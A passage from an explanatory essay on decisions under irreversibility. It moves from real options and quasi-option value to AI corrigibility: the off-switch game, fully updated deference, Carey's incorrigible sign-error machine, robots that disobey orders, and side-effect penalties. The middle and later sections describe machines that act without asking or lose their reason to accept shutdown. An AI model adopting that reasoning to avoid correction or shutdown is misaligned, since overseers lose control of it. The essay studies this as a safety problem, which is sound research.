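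As with the owner's answer, waiting helps only if the news is bad. If the price falls, a firm that has already built loses $200. If it rises, a firm that waited has missed a year's sales but paid for the factory later, which leaves it about $27 worse off than if it had built at once. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the $86 difference is half of $200 minus half of $27. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment, and the firm should build at once.

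In reality the uncertainty doesn't end after a year. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out in 1986 what a firm should do if the value of a project, V, drifts up and down at random indefinitely. The firm should pay the irrecoverable cost I only when V reaches a threshold V*:

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the project's volatility, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes in value. The cost of delay, δ, is the yearly income the firm misses by not yet owning the project, as a fraction of the project's value. β is always greater than 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more valuable the project has to be before the firm should invest. In Pindyck's baseline, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, which makes β exactly 2.

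| Volatility σ | Cost of delay δ | Interest rate r | β | Invest when the project is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 times its cost |
| 30% | 4% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.76 times its cost |
| 20% | 8% | 4% | 3.56 | 1.39 times its cost |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 1.56 | 2.78 times its cost |

Higher volatility raises the threshold because a firm that waits can avoid a fall in value and still benefit from a rise. A higher cost of delay lowers the threshold. If delay cost nothing, the firm would never invest, and if the cost of delay were very high, the firm should invest as soon as the project was worth more than its cost. A higher interest rate raises the threshold because it reduces the present value of a cost paid later.

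The formula suits an oil field better than a database copy. The price of oil will go on changing, while somebody either needs the copy or does not, and the agent is trying to find out which. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study a problem closer to the agent's. A decision-maker chooses between a reward of known value and another whose value it can only estimate from repeated noisy observations. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, then after j observations the next one can improve the expected reward by at most:

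s / √(2π × j(j + 1))

The improvement is largest when the two rewards currently look equally good, and the bound shrinks as observations accumulate. Suppose s is 10, waiting for each observation subtracts 1 from the payoff, and claiming a reward subtracts nothing. The bound is 2.82 after one observation, 1.63 after two, 1.15 after three and 0.89 after four. Since 0.89 is less than 1, the decision-maker knows before it starts that it should never wait for a fifth. It may do better to stop sooner if one reward already looks much better than the other.

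### Adding a hedge

Suppose that, besides deleting the copy or keeping it where it is, the agent can move it to cheap storage. This frees the disk but costs something, and is worth 7 whether or not anyone needs the copy. Such an action is a hedge, because it does tolerably well however the uncertainty resolves.

If the agent has to choose today, moving the copy is now the best action, with an expected utility of 7 compared with 4.5 for deleting it. The owner's answer is still useful, but less so. If the owner is always right, the agent will delete the copy after "not needed" and move it after "needed", for an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 = 9.85, so the answer is worth 2.85, compared with 5 without the hedge. If the owner is right 90% of the time, asking first has an expected utility of 8.05 + 0.14 × 7 = 9.03, and the answer is worth 2.03 instead of 3.55.

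We can now compare these figures with the cost of delay, c, for the owner who is right 90% of the time.

| Cost of delay | Best plan with the hedge | Best plan without it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.03 | wait for the answer | wait for the answer |
| 2.03 to 3.55 | move the copy now | wait for the answer |
| Above 3.55 | move the copy now | delete the copy now |

An agent with a good hedge should be less willing to wait, and an agent without one should delete the copy at once only when delay would lose a lot of utility. If the agent can hedge by moving the copy, deleting at once is better than moving it only when the credence that someone needs it is below 3/110, or about 0.027, so deleting at once is never best at a credence of 0.05. At a credence of 0.01, deleting has an expected utility of 8.9 and the owner's answer is worth only 0.67, so the agent should delete immediately if waiting would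 lose more utility than that.

A poor hedge makes waiting more valuable instead. If moving the copy were worth only 4, an agent that had to choose today would still delete it. But after a "needed" answer, moving the copy would be better than leaving it on the disk, so the answer would be worth 4.11, compared with 3.55 without the hedge. The answer's value falls below 3.55 only when the hedge is worth more than about 5.2.

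These calculations treat moving the copy as final, but the agent could move it today, ask the owner, and delete it from storage tomorrow. Moving the copy yields 3 units less utility than a safe deletion. Suppose 1 of those units is the effort of moving it and the other 2 are the future storage bill, which a later deletion would save. Moving first and asking afterwards has an expected utility of 0.855 × 9 − 0.005 × 101 + 0.14 × 7 = 8.17, which is always better than moving the copy and leaving it there. Moving first also lets the other job start as soon as the disk is free, so it is better than waiting if the delay reduces utility by more than 0.86. An agent should therefore look for a hedge it can reverse, so that it can still use information that arrives after it has acted.

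### When better prospects of learning reduce caution

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) proves that for an all-or-nothing choice like deletion, an agent should be more cautious now the more it expects to learn later. Better information makes waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of the irreversible action, so it can never turn a decision to wait into a decision to act. Epstein finds the same pattern for a planner who can pave any share of a region's farmland. The more the planner will learn before the next round of road-building, the less it should pave now.

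But the pattern fails for a person deciding how much to save. Someone who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to spend less today, because spending is irreversible and they will be able to invest their savings more wisely. They also have a reason to spend more, because wiser investment will make them better off later, so they have less need to save. In Epstein's model, the outcome depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly the value of extra spending falls as they spend more. Better prospects of learning lead them to save more if their risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and make no difference if it is exactly 1.

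*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies this to the precautionary principle, according to which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption over two periods. Scientists will learn more about the toxicity before the second period. This gives people a reason to consume more now, because they can expect to be better off later. But it also gives prudent people a reason to consume less now, because their later exposure will vary more with what the scientists find.

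If v is the utility of consumption in the second period, the prospect of learning leads to lower consumption today when:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left side is "absolute prudence", which measures how strongly a person wants to save when their future becomes riskier. The right side is twice the person's absolute risk aversion. For people with constant relative risk aversion, the condition holds only if their relative risk aversion is below 1, as in Epstein's savings problem. Empirical estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, so economists cannot assume that the condition holds. The condition is also not a general law, as the proofs cover only one family of utility functions, small risks, and risks with two possible outcomes.

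Gollier and colleagues also run a numerical example in which scientific evidence can shift the probabilities of high and low damage from 50:50 to 70:30 in either direction. With a utility function that meets the condition, the prospect of this evidence cuts present consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove any of the toxic product later, consumption falls below 2. With a utility function that fails the condition, irreversibility still favours caution, but the other effects work against it and may be stronger. Gollier and Treich later conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the argument from expected learning to precaution has a weak economic basis.

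Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think this is too pessimistic. One of Epstein's apparent exceptions is a firm that must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Better prospects of learning may lead the firm to buy more machinery or less, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues reply that this also determines which choice is more flexible. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can still vary its output widely, but otherwise it needs more machines to do so. In both cases, the firm that expects to learn shifts towards the more flexible choice. They accept that the savings problem is a real exception, but in their simulations it results from a strong preference for even spending over time, not from risk aversion.

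The simple rule is safe for a single decision to delete or keep something, as long as the agent's utilities are fixed. It is less safe when an agent decides how much of a resource to use up. Suppose an agent has a fixed computing budget for a week of similar jobs and expects to find a more efficient method tomorrow. If its owner wants equally good work every day, the agent should probably use more of the budget today, because the remaining jobs will need less.

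### Options that expire

Waiting can close options as well as keep them open. A patent may run out, a competitor may enter the market, or an administrator may wipe the server that holds the only copy of a database. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, model decisions in which the agent's information improves from stage to stage while some of its possible actions expire. They call actions that will still be available at the next stage "persistent", and compare three ways of using them:

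- J_now is the value of taking the best persistent action now.
- J_delay is the value of choosing a persistent action now but carrying it out at the next stage.
- J_adapt is the value of waiting for the new information, then choosing and acting.

The information gained is J_adapt − J_delay, which is never negative. The delay cost is an upper limit on what the agent can lose by delaying any persistent action until the next stage, so J_now − J_delay cannot exceed it. If the delay cost is no greater than the information gained, J_adapt is at least as high as J_now. The agent can then ignore the persistent actions for now and choose among the expiring ones, which include letting the present stage end.

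Suppose the offer of cheap storage expires tonight, before the owner answers. Deleting the copy and keeping it are persistent actions, for which J_now is 4.5, J_delay is 4.5 − c and J_adapt is 8.05 − c, where c is the loss from delay. The information gained is 3.55. If c is no more than that, the agent should not delete the copy today and only has to decide whether to move it or let the offer lapse. Moving it is worth 7 and waiting is worth 8.05 − c, so the agent should move the copy if c is more than 1.05. This threshold was 2.03 when the storage offer was permanent.

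If the agent would lose more by delaying than it would gain from the information, it still cannot decide from this comparison alone, because the comparison covers all the persistent actions together and some of them may still be better left until later. The agent also has to consider individually each persistent action that would be better, if taken now, than the best expiring one.

Liu and colleagues tested the principle by training programs with reinforcement learning to order stock for a simulated shop. A cheap supplier stopped taking orders before the demand forecast improved, while a more expensive one took orders until later. Programs that could use only the cheap supplier at the first stage scored 132.5 points higher on average than programs that could use either. Waiting to use the expensive supplier carried no penalty, so the extra option could not have harmed a perfect decision-maker,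 but it seems to have made the task harder to learn.

The experimenters then added a surcharge for late orders from the expensive supplier. At a surcharge of 1 per unit, forbidding early orders from that supplier ruled out some of the best choices, which lost an average of 2.6 points in the situations they compared. Even so, the restricted programs scored 209.9 points higher than the unrestricted ones. At higher surcharges, the unrestricted programs scored higher. A fixed rule to postpone everything that can wait may therefore help an imperfect agent when delay does little harm, but the agent needs a way to make exceptions as delay becomes more harmful.

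### Learning by small trials

The case for waiting depends on information arriving whether or not the agent acts. If the agent can learn only by acting, waiting has a downside and no quasi-option value. The best choice may then be a small action that the agent can reverse.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better technology. Deployment has a large irrecoverable cost I, and the system may capture only part of any later improvement in the technology. Waiting avoids that risk but teaches the firm nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot costs p and raises the firm's capability from k to k + ℓ, after which the firm can still decide not to deploy. If M is the quality of next year's technology, A is the scale of the potential benefit and b is the discount factor, a pilot is at least as good as waiting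 when:

p ≤ b × E[max{A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0} − max{AkM − I, 0}]

The right side is how much the pilot is expected to add to the value of the later decision. A pilot that produces an impressive demonstration but no lasting skill has an ℓ close to zero, so it is worth very little. In one of Tewari's illustrations, if the deployed system captures a fifth of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If it captures four-fifths, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real returns.

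The pilot in this model makes the firm more capable by a known amount, but it does not reveal whether the project is a good idea, and finding that out is often the main reason for a trial. The database agent could run a trial for that purpose by renaming the copy for a day, so that any program that depends on it will fail. Watching the disk would show only whether a program opens the copy, while renaming it can also show whether the program works without it.

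Suppose that if someone needs the copy, something will visibly fail during the day with probability 0.8. Suppose also that such a failure does 10 units of harm before the agent restores the name. If nothing fails, the agent's credence that someone needs the copy falls to 0.01/0.96, or about 0.010, and it can delete the copy. Without the storage option, the trial has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 0.04 × 10 = 8.1, compared with 4.5 for deleting at once. The trial is about as good as asking the owner, but it would be a bad idea if a day's failure could do as much harm as losing the copy.

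### Who will use the option

The value of waiting also depends on who will make the later decision. Suppose another agent will take over tomorrow, and there is a probability ε that it will delete the copy without reading the owner's answer. If it reads the answer, waiting is worth 9.03, counting the option of moving the copy to storage. If it doesn't, waiting is worth only 4.5. Even if the delay itself does no harm, the present agent should move the copy to storage today if ε is above about 0.45, provided its successor will leave the stored copy alone.

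This matters for arguments that appeal to moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or valuable. Suppose a government could eradicate a species of mosquito that spreads malaria, and has a credence of 0.2 that the species has enough moral value of its own to make eradication wrong. On some common scale, eradication is worth 30 if the species has no such value and −50 if it does, so the expected value of eradicating it now is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 14. If further moral inquiry would settle the question and the government would act on the result, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 30 = 24, minus the harm that malaria does in the meantime. The option to decide later is therefore worth 10, and the government should wait if that harm is less than 10.

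But a later government might ignore an inconvenient conclusion. If it would respect a finding against eradication only 30% of the time, the option is worth 3 instead of 10, which no longer justifies a delay that loses 5. This probability should reflect how likely the later government is to hold back if eradication is wrong, and a good record of following advice to go ahead is little evidence of that. The people who would most need to change course may also be the least likely to do so, in which case relying on an average level of trust in future decision-makers would overstate the value of leaving the choice to them.

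Moral inquiry also has no equivalent of an owner who is right 90% of the time. Opinions may change because people have found better arguments, or because fashions and interests have changed, and only the first kind of change gives the present government a reason to defer. Philosophers disagree about whether we can put the stakes of rival moral views on a common scale, as the numbers above do. Without such a scale, the government cannot say how much malaria would justify ending the delay. It might do better to hedge, for example by eradicating the mosquito in the wild while keeping a captive population. Later generations could then restore the species if they came to value it, provided every government in between had kept the captive population alive.

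## Models of a machine that waits for a human's verdict

An agent that asks the database's owner a question still makes the decision itself. It could instead propose an action and let a person approve or reject it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to study when a machine has an incentive to do this. The paper addresses the worry that a machine with a fixed goal will usually have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

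In the game, the machine's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain about U, the human's utility from some action. The machine moves first and has three options.

- **Act.** The machine goes ahead without asking, which is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Wait.** The machine proposes the action. The human either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

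The human knows U and, if rational, allows the action only when U is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

To see why, let G be what the good cases add to the action's expected utility, and L what the bad cases subtract from it. Acting is worth G − L and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth G, because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is therefore the smaller of G and L, which is never negative. This is Good's theorem with the human's verdict as the finding. For the database copy and an owner who is always right, G is 9.5 and L is 5, so waiting is better than deleting by 5, as before.

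The proof works only if the human's verdict is related to U. If the human allowed the action at random with probability p, waiting would be worth p(G − L), which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The machine therefore has a reason to let a well-informed human switch it off, but no reason to leave itself exposed to a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning.

### When asking stops being worthwhile

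Neth illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and the hotel will then be worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

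Now suppose Rob is more confident, and thinks her utility is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but has much less to gain from it.

So small an advantage is easily lost. Suppose that with probability e, Rob receives the opposite of the answer Alice would give if she reported her preference correctly. If she wants the hotel, Rob books it only when the answer gets through. If she does not want it, Rob books it only when the answer is wrong, which loses 5 on average. Asking is then worth:

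0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e

This is less than 40 if e is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. In general, when acting is better than doing nothing, asking is worthwhile only if e is below L/(G + L). The threshold falls quickly as Rob becomes more confident.

| Rob's range for Alice's utility | Booking without asking | Asking, with no errors | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
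|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The threshold also depends on how bad the bad cases are. If Rob keeps the range from −10 to 90 but adds a 1% chance that the hotel would be a disaster with a utility of −1,000, it should ask unless the error rate is above about 21%. A confident machine can therefore still have a strong reason to wait before a drastic action, if it considers disaster likely enough.

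Errors do less damage if people make them mainly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β makes the human less reliable. If β is 2 and Rob's range is −10 to 90, Alice gives the wrong verdict about 2.8% of the time, more than twice the threshold in the table. But nearly all her mistakes concern hotels she would only slightly like or dislike, so asking is still worth about 40.44.

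When the machine's credences about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is:

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(the human overrules the machine)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. The first term is what the machine gains because the human is more likely to allow the action when U is higher. The second is what it would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's choices hardly depend on U, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

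Designers might try to strengthen the incentive to wait by making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made waiting more attractive but also made the machine less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Asking may also take up the human's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists free feedback as one of the theorem's three assumptions, along with a rational human and a game played only once. In the hotel example with a range from −10 to 90, Rob should stop asking if a question reduces the value by more than 0.5.

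### Deferring is more than learning

Neth gives two reasons why an artificial agent might not defer. It may not value learning, since it may fall under one of the exceptions to Good's theorem. It may also be unsure that the human's verdict will reveal what the human wants. The human might be lying, self-deceived or answering strategically, and hearing the answer more clearly would not solve any of these problems.

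Deferring can be worth less than acting at once without contradicting Good's theorem, because the theorem is about learning. An agent that learns Alice's answer can still choose what to do, while an agent that defers must do what she says. If the error rate is 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, which is less than the 40 from booking at once. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever Alice says. After a "no", his credence that she wants the hotel is only about 0.16, but she would gain 45 on average if she did and lose only 5 if she didn't.

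Neth accepts that a machine with good reason to think a "no" is mistaken should ignore it, if the machine's initial credences are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying a machine's initial credences about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Designers also could not safely program the machine to assume that people always report their preferences accurately, since it will need a realistic picture of people for many other tasks.

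Neth describes a dilemma in proving that machines will defer. A proof based on strong assumptions, such as that the machine has perfect access to our preferences, may not apply to real machines. Weaker assumptions apply to more machines, but little can be proved from them.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game gives the human all the relevant information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption but still assume a rational human and shared payoffs. They find that a machine with private information sometimes acts without asking, even when both players play optimally.

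Their first example is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the machine knows whether it has written legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, which is worth −1, but modern code crashes version 1.0, which is worth −5. Not running the code is worth 0.

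If the machine always waits, the human cannot tell which code it has written. She will reject the code on version 1.0, where its average value is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where its average value is 2, so this plan is worth 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. The human still allows modern code only on version 2.0, and the plan is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. If the machine could first tell her which code it had written, it could always wait, and the plan would be worth 2.

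One might expect a better-informed human to be asked more often, but a variant of the example shows that she may be asked less. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, with these values for running the code:

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine should always wait. She will allow the code on 2.0 and reject it otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run code A at once and wait only with code B, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

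With the extra digit, the human and the machine can reject only the worst case, code B on version 1.0, and run the code in the other five. This requires the machine to run code A without asking. If it always waited, the human would reject everything on version 1.0, because the average value there is −2, and they would lose the 1 from code A. Always waiting would be worth 7/6. New information makes new plans possible, and the best of them may involve more or less waiting than before.

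Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the machine more messages to send, or the human fewer, can make the machine wait less in optimal play. Both results depend on limits to what the two can communicate. If the machine can report everything it knows, there is an optimal plan in which it always waits. There is an optimal plan in which it never waits if the human can report everything they know.

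By construction, a machine that goes ahead in these examples does what is best for the human on average. Going ahead becomes a worry if the payoffs leave out something she cares about. Garber and colleagues note that this is likely because the usual ways of writing down payoffs cannot express every human preference. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Machines with mistaken models of people

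A machine that learns what someone wants has less reason to obey them over time, even without private information. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers an imperfect human's preferences from the series of orders she gives it. Any single order may be a mistake, but the robot can infer what she wants more accurately from many orders together than from the next one alone. The optimal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better than a blindly obedient robot by sometimes disobeying, and in simulations it eventually followed only the orders that were best for her.

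Those results assume that the robot has the right model of human preferences. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore suggest erring towards a model with too many features. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders. If the model can't explain them, the robot should keep obeying.

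*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that more evidence would not correct. A machine can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, so that the machine values the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. A machine with this error remains uncertain about the risky plan but prefers it in either case, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice. There is a 5% chance that the machine has the error and the risky plan is worth −50, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected payoff. This makes the expected payoff negative whatever instructions the human gives.

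If the programmers instead build in a rule that the machine stops when told to, the human can get an expected payoff of 0.9. Carey argues that a shutdown command should depend only on one small, carefully verified module, so that it works even if the rest of the machine has errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey shows that some simple ways of adjusting the machine's rewards do not ensure this.

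Correction can fail because of how a machine interprets a person's behavior. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping a person build one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the second, putting a block at the side or on top is equally good. If the person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side, the robot's credence in that shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, the new credence is still below 1/2, so the robot completes the wrong shape before the person can correct it.

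The problem disappears if the robot expects people to choose their moves partly to show what they want. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side indicates that the person wants the first. Expecting this makes the robot easier to correct without changing its initial credence, but it would not help with Carey's sign error.

### Fully updated deference

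Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's verdict is the machine's only source of information about U. If Rob could work out Alice's utility exactly from her past bookings, it could get the full 40.5 without letting her decide. Following her verdict would then add nothing if she never made mistakes, and would lower Rob's result if she did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made this into a general objection, the "problem of fully updated deference". A machine that defers because it is uncertain loses that reason once it expects no more information worth getting, even if some uncertainty remains. It can also foresee that moment. If it expects to learn what it needs by staying switched on, it may prefer that to letting people switch it off now, even while it is still uncertain.

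Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that is sure people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Once people have told it their favourite colour, it regards nothing else they say as useful. The machine was designed to learn what people want, but its initial assumptions excluded the truth, so it grew more confident as it learned but was still wrong.

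Russell replies that the example goes wrong because of those assumptions. A machine should start with credences that do not rule out people's actual preferences, and it will act cautiously and ask permission while it learns. If it ends up with a goal that differs from theirs by only 0.1%, they will probably still be much better off than without it. Russell adds that "do nothing and keep observing" is also an action the machine can propose. If there is any chance that people would object to the machine doing nothing, for instance because it is using scarce resources, it has a reason to ask about that too.

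Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how to write down initial assumptions that would lead a machine to human values, no matter how much it observed. If somebody did, the machine would be safe because it had the right goal, but it still would not let anyone change that goal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is over whether a machine could form a wrong model of human preferences that people could not correct.

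Russell's reply shows that uncertainty can make a machine cautious while it is learning, and that losing its reason to defer is harmless if it has learned the right thing. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine has learned the wrong thing. Carey's sign error and Neth's strange initial credences are such cases, and the machine's uncertainty provides no protection in either. On this point Yudkowsky's objection seems correct.

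### Deference as a standing commitment

Designers could instead make a machine defer whether or not it expects to learn anything. In the hotel example, with an error rate of 2% and a range from −10 to 90, a Rob that always asks and obeys expects 0.32 less utility than if it booked without asking. But if Rob's range is backwards, and Alice's utility is really between −90 and 10, booking without asking would lose 40 on average, while asking would lose only 0.32. The designers should therefore want Rob to ask and obey if they think the chance of such a mistake is more than 0.8%.

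If Rob shared that 0.8% doubt, it would have the same reason to obey and would need no separate commitment. This is essentially Russell's approach. A commitment is useful against mistakes that designers fear but cannot describe well enough to include in a machine's credences.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi formally models a machine with separate utilities for deference, keeping its off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and its task. Nayebi weights these so that the task comes last and no amount of success at it can compensate for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such a machine accepts correction in the partially observable off-switch game, where Garber and colleagues' machine sometimes does not wait. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise requires a machine's preferences about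 its task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. In an interview that Wilbin summarises, Max Harms goes further and proposes training an agent whose only goal is to remain correctable, because any other main goal would give it reasons to resist correction.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that deference need not be such an unusual preference. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep working, but prefer to stop if asked. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, but a preference for complying with requests would remain even when the machine had nothing more to learn from them.

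A standing commitment to defer has its own drawbacks. The machine will obey mistaken orders, as Milli and colleagues' obedient robot does, and it needs a way to decide whose orders count, or it would defer to the toddler. Ranking deference first also shifts the difficulty to defining deference. If the designers make a sign error in that definition, Carey's objection applies again, though a short rule about stopping is probably easier to check than a full account of human preferences. Developers' written rules for language models also include commitments of this kind.

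### Systems that do not maximize an explicit utility

A language model has no list of possible values of U, and nothing in its architecture obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility, as Neth acknowledges. Astral Codex Ten adds that developers who train a model by gradually adjusting it towards better-scoring outputs have no natural place to insert uncertainty about its goal. Russell replies that this is a limit of deep learning, not of AI in general, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that can be programmed directly.

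The models can still help predict what training will encourage. Garber and colleagues point out that their results apply to any learning algorithm that finds the optimal policies. If a system's overseers are slow or often wrong, developers who reward it only for the value of completed tasks are rewarding it for asking them less. But training may not find the optimal policy. The system may keep asking when that no longer increases its reward, or never learn to ask when it would.

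Developers can also reward asking directly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case. Its machine has no built-in uncertainty about human preferences and learns when to act and when to ask from the rewards for each. Such a machine could ask as often during training as one that asks because it is uncertain, but the two could behave differently once they became confident or met an unreliable overseer.

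How such habits carry over to new situations is an empirical question. Thorstad criticises a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which a system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In some unfamiliar situations, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that this treats training as if it taught the system nothing about new cases. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes, Thorstad argues, is also unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a system that has often stopped when people asked may stop in situations it has never encountered.

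The off-switch game suggests a way to test why a system asks for a verdict. If the system is weighing the verdict's value, it should ask less as it becomes more confident, as its overseer becomes less reliable or as questions take more time or effort, and more as the possible harm grows. A system that asks equally often under all these conditions is probably following a habit or a rule, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to stop asking when it becomes certain.

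## Simulated agents trained to keep options open

Designers can also make an agent keep options open for later knowledge without giving it credences about what that knowledge will be. They add a term to the agent's reward that depends on how many options its actions leave open. Researchers developed the main versions of this method between 2018 and 2020 for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. Designers often notice a mistake in the reward only after seeing what the agent does. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli point out in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that correcting the reward is then futile if the agent has already done irreversible damage.

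### Counting what an agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that has to cross a room with a vase in its way and an agent that has to make an omelette. The first should walk around the vase, but the second cannot avoid breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

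total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the present state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and β is the weight of the penalty. Their measure d, called relative reachability, takes three steps to calculate. The agent first works out how easily it could get from any state x to any state y:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and the maximum is over the agent's possible ways of acting. If γ is below 1, slow journeys count for less. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever arriving. For each state y, the agent then subtracts its reachability from s from its reachability from s′, treating any gain as zero. Finally, it averages the losses over all |S| states:

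d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a room is three squares wide and three deep, with a box on the central square. The agent pushes the box by walking into it and cannot pull. The box can be on any of nine squares and the agent on any of the other eight, which makes 72 states, and at the start the agent can reach them all. Once the box is against a wall, the agent can only push it along that wall. Once it is in a corner, the agent cannot move it at all. With γ = 1 and the starting state as the baseline, the penalties are:

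| Position of the box | States still reachable | Penalty for being unable to return | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 24 | 1 | 0.67 |
| In a corner | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |

An agent that tries only to preserve its ability to return to the start has no reason to prefer the wall to the corner, since it loses that ability either way. Relative reachability gives it a reason by penalizing the corner more than the wall. Suppose clearing the central square is worth 1, and a mistake in the reward adds 0.1 if the box ends up in a corner. If the penalty applies once, at the end, the agent will use the corner when β is below 0.45 and the wall when β is between 0.45 and 1.5. Above 1.5, it will leave the box where it is.

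Deleting the database copy makes every state that contains the copy unreachable, so the penalty is the same whether the agent's credence that someone needs the copy is 0.05 or 0.006. Quasi-option value, by contrast, depends on that credence. The method therefore suits an agent that knows nothing about what people need, but the owner's answer cannot reduce the penalty.

### What to compare the present with

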